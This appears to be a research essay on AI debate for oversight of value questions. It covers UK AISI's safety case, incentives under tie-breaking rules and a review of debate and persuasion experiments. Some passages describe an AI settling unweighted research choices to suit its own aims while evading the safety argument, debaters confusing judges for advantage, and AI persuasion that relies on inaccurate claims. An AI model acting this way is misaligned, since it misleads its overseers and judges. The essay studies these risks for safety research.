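UK AISI's safety case in effect uses a sorting rule of this kind. For a system that does AI research inside a company, UK AISI allows only conceptual and empirical questions, excluding those that involve "(some notion of) value judgements". Developers would log and monitor their conversations with the system to enforce this limit. The motive is sensible, since the argument needs human judges who don't make large systematic errors, and UK AISI expects moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research than elsewhere.

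But the same document says that one copy of the system will help developers with "prioritising" research directions. A second copy works alone in a sealed datacentre, perhaps for twelve hours at a time, doing work that would take people a week or two. According to UK AISI, debates about its work could be about whether a step is "the right next action" for answering a research question, or whether a finished paper is informative. Answering these questions probably requires weighing one goal against another.

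Suppose researchers must choose between two monitors that look for sabotage. They test both on 1,000 pieces of work, of which 10 contain sabotage. The first monitor catches 95% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 10% of the honest work. The second catches 85% and wrongly flags 1%. On average, the first misses one fewer case of sabotage and raises about 89 more false alarms. The first is better if one missed case is worse than 89 false alarms; otherwise, the second is better. Choosing between them doesn't require a moral theory, but two engineers who agree on all the test results could still choose differently.

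The exclusion can probably hold for moral and political questions, such as who should have access to the finished system, but it can't extend to every question whose answer depends on how to weigh outcomes, because research is full of those. A workable version would have people set the weights first. One of UK AISI's sample tasks already does this by specifying which measure to optimise. Another calls for an "appropriate" rule for storing context, which leaves the system to decide how to trade speed against memory. An agent might face hundreds of such choices over twelve hours, and its instructions will not cover them all.

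The safety argument also doesn't cover the choices that the instructions miss. UK AISI defines honesty as giving correct answers, and argues that debate training can keep the share of mistakes below some bound. If neither monitor is better without a weighting, choosing either one is not a mistake. A system could therefore settle every such choice to suit its own aims and still make no mistakes by this definition. The free choices among equally good programs pose a similar problem, but here the options can differ in ways people care about.

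UK AISI mentions two devices, but neither seems to help here. The first lets debaters block certain claims that people tend to get wrong. If it were extended to weightings, Bob could block Alice's whole case by calling it a moral appeal. The second, prover-estimator debate, returns no answer when an argument is unstable. The board's argument might be unstable, since changing *k* from 52 to 53 reverses the verdict. UK AISI describes this outcome as safe but not useful, which is fair for a research question that can wait, but 160 people will die if the board gets no answer.

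### Acting without a verdict

Anyone who uses debate to choose an action needs a rule for what to do when the debate produces no winner. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system facing conflicting values has only three options when it must act, and that all three are flawed. The system can weigh the values implicitly, but this assumes a common scale, which the conflict rules out. It can break the tie arbitrarily, which the paper says abandons any claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can defer to people on every decision, which takes too much of their time.

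The objection to arbitrary choice seems too strong. If A and B are both acceptable and the board can't rank them, choosing by coin toss doesn't go against anyone's values. A more practical concern is the incentives each rule gives the debaters. Suppose the judge will choose B 70% of the time if the debate stays clear, but Alice can confuse matters enough to leave the judge undecided.

If the rule is to toss a coin, confusion raises A's chance of funding from 30% to 50%, which helps the debater who is behind. The coin toss also weakens the incentive to improve a programme. If the judge is undecided whether A saves 100 people or 109, Alice gains nothing against B by finding a way to save the other nine. But flattery can't influence a coin toss, and each of the 160 people gets an equal chance of rescue, which some people would consider fair. Others would object that it gives the group of 100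 no better odds than the group of 60.

Defaults create stronger incentives. If the board renews last year's programme whenever the judge is undecided, and last year's programme was A, confusing the judge raises A's chance from 30% to 100%. If the default is B, Bob has a reason to obscure the debate and Alice has a reason to keep it clear. A default can still be worth using if it is much safer than the alternative, such as continuing an old treatment instead of trying a new one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* includes a default in its model, in which a person chooses a given act unless the alternative is better.

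Making inaction the default here gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to prevent a decision. If an undecided debate counts as a draw and the board then funds nothing, Alice scores better by preventing a decision than by having a clear debate, which she would lose 70% of the time. Everyone she was arguing to save would die, but neither debater's score depends on what happens to the patients.

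A vote always produces a winner if the number of judges is odd. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority is more reliable than its members if each is right more often than not and they judge independently. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On the question of *k*, the same arithmetic shows only that a view held by 60% of the population will usually win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also examines collective judging and finds that judges who are highly confident after a debate are more reliable. But it measures reliability by agreement with a known answer, so the result doesn't carry over to a choice between lives and years.

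A vote may still be a fair way for people to decide how to spend their own money, but it gives debaters a reason to concentrate on the few judges who could go either way. If 45 judges firmly favour B, 40 firmly favour A and 16 are undecided, Bob, arguing for B, needs 6 of the 16 for a majority, and Alice, arguing for A, needs 11. Both will say whatever appeals to those 16, and arguments that would matter to the other 85 may never come up. Picking one judge at random and following their verdict would at least give the smaller camp a chance of winning in proportion to its size.

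The last possibility is to return the choice to the board, with a statement of what the debate has established. For the two programmes, the debaters could report that A saves 40 more people, that B adds 2,100 more years, and that A is better only for someone who credits each rescue with more than 52.5 years regardless of age. How well this works depends on how the debaters are rewarded. If Alice wins when the board picks A, she will slant the statement towards A, and the board will face the same persuasion the judge did. If the judge rewards the debater who gives the more useful and accurate statement, and does so before anyone knows the board's decision, each debater has a reason to correct the other's figures and neither gains from the board's choice.

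This takes up the board's time, but the board need not do it for every decision. It could write down a value of *k* for later debates to apply. At 30, for example, B wins by 5,400 to 4,500, and Alice and Bob would have only the facts to argue about. The board should choose the value before hearing either of them, and record a range as well as a single figure, so that a debate can show when the result depends on where in the range *k* lies. If the range were 40 to 70, the debate would end without a verdict, and the board would have to choose between the two programmes before the end of the month.

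## Experiments on questions where people disagree

The best-known debate experiments count how often the judge is right, so they need questions with an answer key. A researcher could not test debate on the health board's choice this way, because that choice depends on *k*, the years the board credits to each rescue.

### Experiments with an answer key

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people argued for assigned answers to questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but had language models debate. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared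 with 60% and 48% for judges who saw no arguments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. For each question, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also measures success by the judge's accuracy.

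*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the results of 2023 and 2024 as showing that judges do worse with a lone adviser than with a debate. But in one comparison from the 2023 experiment, where GPT-4 played both the debaters and the adviser, human judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with the adviser.

Accuracy of this kind matters for value questions too, because the board needs correct figures for lives and years. But it doesn't measure whether a judge recognises a tie. For example, a researcher who made 23 the only correct answer to "Name a prime between 20 and 30" would count 29 as a mistake. For a colour between red and orange, the score would measure only how often the judge agreed with whoever wrote the answer key.

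The 2023 experiment still included a few arguable questions. Debaters rated the answer key after each debate and called 10% of the questions totally ambiguous or arguable. Suppose a test has 90 clear questions and 10 arguable ones. A judge who gets every clear question right and matches the key on half of the arguable ones scores 95. So does a judge who gets five clear questions wrong but matches the key on all ten arguable ones by guessing what the question's writer had in mind. The judges in the experiment were trying to pick the answer that the writer had marked as correct, so even an arguable question had a definite answer. Khan and colleagues removed most of this problem by keeping only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous.

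*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that debate may work differently on political and ethical issues. It adds that a system answering real users would have to resolve ambiguity using the user's situation, reasons and values. The debaters might need to question the user before committing to an answer, and they might talk the user into a framing that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

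### Whether a model will call a tie

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues at Meta tested what five language models do when people disagree and a neutral answer is available. They collected about 900 questions, each with two opposing answers, from ten datasets. When they had data on how people answered, they mostly kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

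Each model first answered the questions directly, and could call a question debatable or agree with both sides. Two copies of the model then debated for three rounds, each defending an assigned answer, and a third copy judged the debate by choosing a winner or declaring a tie. The judge read each debate in both orders.

The table gives averages over the five models for six of the datasets. Radharapu and colleagues group the questions by their source of disagreement, so the "kind" column applies the distinctions from earlier sections.

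| Question | Kind | Neutral when answering directly | Tie after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | Underspecified or tied | 94% | 54% |
| Are there parallel universes? | Definite, but nobody knows | 91% | 34% |
| Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | Definite and controversial | 88% | 32% |
| Are two US immigration measures good for America? | Value, with disputed facts | 95% | 32% |
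| Should one patient be paralysed to save four from paralysis? | Value | 65% | 22% |
| Did a father cause his son's injury by arriving late? | Vague, because of "cause" | 41% | 21% |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve the neutrality models show when they answer directly. Their figures support this, but don't show that the arguing is responsible. When the researchers had each model choose between two short written answers without a debate, ties were rarer than after a debate in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. On questions of taste, for example, GPT-4o called a tie 22% of the time without a debate and 62.5% of the time after one. The judge's instructions also differed between the two setups, but asking a model to compare two answers seems to reduce its neutrality more than showing it a debate about them.

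The format of the judgement can affect how often a model calls a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie on 3% of the questions about causes when it compared the two answers directly. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, the scores were equal 79% of the time. Equal scores are likely on a scale with so few steps, and the judges gave most well-written answers high marks. Models were also neutral less often when the instructions didn't offer that option. On questions with conflicting evidence, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time with the option and 31% without it.

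A high rate of ties is not necessarily good, since a judge that called every debate a tie would get a perfect neutrality score. On questions about which event best explained a story, the smaller Llama model was neutral 10% of the time when it answered directly and 59% of the time after debate. It may have identified that both explanations were reasonable, or it may have failed to follow the arguments. To rule out the second possibility, the researchers would have needed to include questions with clear answers and check that the ties disappeared on those.

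The neutral option also covers replies that call for different actions. One version of the instructions told the model to answer "both" if it was undecided or saw merit in several views. "Nobody can say" is a good reply about parallel universes and "it depends on the listener" is a good reply about live music, but both count as neutral. Radharapu and colleagues accept that a developer may sometimes want a model to take a side even when people disagree.

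### Disputed facts and judges with prior beliefs

People can also disagree strongly about a question that has a definite answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. Judges could question either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and they gave a verdict before and after these rounds. The single adviser argued for the correct answer about half the time.

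Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with the adviser. Rahman and colleagues report an advantage for debate of 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the second was not statistically significant. Both advantages compare accuracy at the end of the sessions, but the groups started from slightly different levels. Relative to their starting accuracy, sceptics gained 7.0 points from debate and 5.0 from the adviser, so debate's advantage for them was only 2 points.

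Having an opponent most clearly helped judges who were already right. When the lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one abandoned it 51% of the time. In debates, between 12% and 20% of such judges did, depending on how confident they had been. Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, although they were still overconfident.

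Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge the debates while imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for models without such a role. The higher accuracy is useful for checking facts, but it would not show whether a model playing a sceptical voter had weighed freedom against health as that voter would.

The study is good evidence that prior beliefs don't make debate useless, but it doesn't cover value questions. If the claim had been that governments should have required masks in schools, judges could still have changed their minds, but the researchers could not have scored those changes as improvements or mistakes.

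### Models that debate moral dilemmas

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* uses questions much closer to the board's. On the internet forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers took the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed them in pairs for up to four rounds. The possible verdicts were that the writer, the other people, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed.

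Most of these are value questions, since the models were given the same description and gave different answers about who was to blame. Many are probably vague too, because "at fault" has borderline cases, and the posts give only one person's account. A model can at least flag an underspecified question by choosing the option to ask for more information.

When the models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. After that, some models changed their verdicts much more often than others.

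| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

All the percentages are shares of the 1,000 dilemmas, so Gemini changed its verdict in almost nine out of ten of its disagreements with GPT, while GPT changed its own in only six dilemmas altogether. GPT's resistance to changing its verdicts is a more likely explanation than its having the better moral argument nearly every time. If so, their agreement mostly reflects GPT's first verdict.

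This pattern changed when the models answered in turn. They agreed within the first round on nearly 90% of the dilemmas when Claude went first, but on only about 40% when GPT did. GPT tended to follow a verdict it had just read, while Claude did not. When both answered at the same time, GPT had hardly ever switched to Claude's verdict, so a designer who tested only that format would have concluded that GPT was independent.

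*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), however, had models play people of different backgrounds in moral debates, and reversing the speaking order did not significantly change their confidence or how often they reached agreement. The two findings may be compatible. Order matters a great deal when one speaker is much more willing than the other to follow, and two roles played by the same model may be about equally willing. The models could also have agreed about as often in both orders but on different verdicts.

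Models may sometimes change their verdicts for reasons largely unrelated to an opponent's arguments. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 100 dilemmas and varied only the structure of the instructions. The verdict changed in 35.2% of cases. Researchers who want to attribute changes to debate therefore need a comparison group of models that answer again without an opponent.

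These exchanges were also not debates in the sense used here, because the instructions told the models to find the correct verdict, no judge chose a winner, and nobody trained them to win. In a further test, the researchers told the models to focus on convincing each other, and the models changed their verdicts less often and agreed less often. The models are now old, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, so the percentages for particular models matter less than the large effect of the format.

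### How far one speaker can move a person

The best evidence about people comes from a large study of one-sided persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

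On average, AI systems moved people about 14 points towards the position. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people about 8 points. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

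The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. They wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were barely able to tell when their partner was making things up.

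Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a board member's *k* moved like this, the change would be weak evidence of what the member would think after long reflection. But the board has to decide by the end of the month, and debate training would reward the debaters for the judge's immediate verdict.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to a children's charity after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

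Policy positions combine disputed facts with values, and the study doesn't separate them. Someone whose position shifts 14 points may have learned what a policy costs, or may have started to care more about the people it helps. The study supports Armstrong's claim that a skilled speaker can change people's positions. It doesn't support his stronger claim that the same person could be moved equally far in either direction, because each speaker argued for only one side.

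It also leaves open what happens when an equally skilled opponent replies. Suppose judges start at 50, and either side's case alone would move them 14 points toward that side. After hearing both, they might all stay at 50, or half might end at 64 and half at 36, depending on who spoke last. The average would be 50 either way. An opponent could also expose false claims, but if each debater made 37 claims, the judge would have 74 to assess. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent helps when one side is wrong, but there is no comparable evidence here for questions where neither side is wrong.

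### An experiment that would separate the cases

A better experiment would compare different kinds of question under the same rules. The researchers would need to classify the questions without relying on their own impressions. They could write questions that a known addition would settle, and pair that addition with one that sounds relevant but should settle nothing.

| Kind | Question | Addition that should settle it | Addition that should not |
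|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | Do cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones? | A decisive measurement | The reason for asking |
| Vague | Is this colour, halfway between red and orange, red? | An agreed cut-off on a colour chart | A more exact measurement of the light |
| Underspecified | Which of these two articles about cats is better? | The reader is a vet | The articles' publication dates |
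| Tied | Which is the better example of a prime, 23 or 29? | The asker wants the smaller one | A proof that both are prime |
| Value | Should the board fund programme A or B? | The board's value for *k* | Confirmation of the figures |

Each of the 40 questions of each kind would appear in its original form and once with each of the two additions, for a total of 600 versions. A separate group of people would first read these versions without any debate, to check that the additions worked as intended. Different judges would then see them under four conditions.

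1. The judge answers alone, then answers again a week later under slightly different instructions. This shows how often verdicts change without any argument.
2. A lone adviser argues for one answer, chosen at random.
3. Two debaters argue for assigned answers, in random order.
4. Two debaters choose their own answers, which may include "both are right", "it depends" and "nobody can say".

In half the sessions under each condition, the judge would have to choose one of the two original answers. In the other half, the judge could also give one of the three further replies, and a judge who chose "it depends" would have to say what the answer depends on. Comparing the halves would show how many firm verdicts judges gave only because they had to choose.

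Accuracy would be the main measure for disputed facts and for every question with an added detail that settles it. On the other versions, the researchers would check whether the judge gave a suitable reply. A judge who called everything a tie would do well on the original question about primes but fail on the version where the asker wants the smaller one. Comparing the versions would therefore distinguish recognizing a tie from being confused, which the neutrality scores in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* could not do.

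The experiment should also measure how much the result depends on the debaters' skill. The researchers could give one side a stronger model, then swap the models and repeat the debate before new judges. If programme A wins 70% of the time with the stronger model and 40% with the weaker one, skill has moved the result by 30 percentage points. If the correct answer about masks wins 85% of the time with the stronger model and 75% with the weaker one, skill has moved that result by only 10 points. Comparing verdicts by speaking order would show how much the result depended on who spoke last.

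For value questions, judges would choose between several pairs of health programmes before the debate, straight after it and a month later. Researchers could use these choices to estimate each judge's range for *k* at each point. A lasting change might be learning or persuasion, and researchers could not tell which from the numbers alone. But if judges moved towards whichever side had the stronger model, and moved back within a month, persuasion would be the better explanation.

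Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% by the usual statistical standards would take about 390 independent verdicts in each group, and several verdicts from one person aren't fully independent. The researchers could first test the design cheaply with model judges, though those results might not hold for people.

Finally, the researchers would train the debaters on the judges' verdicts and run everything again with new questions and new judges. Armstrong worries about what training models to win debates teaches them, but most of the experiments above used models that had not been trained this way. If he is right, training should increase the effect of debating skill more on vague and value questions than on disputed facts. If the effect grows equally on all of them, the cause is more likely to be a general weakness in the judges than the kind of question.
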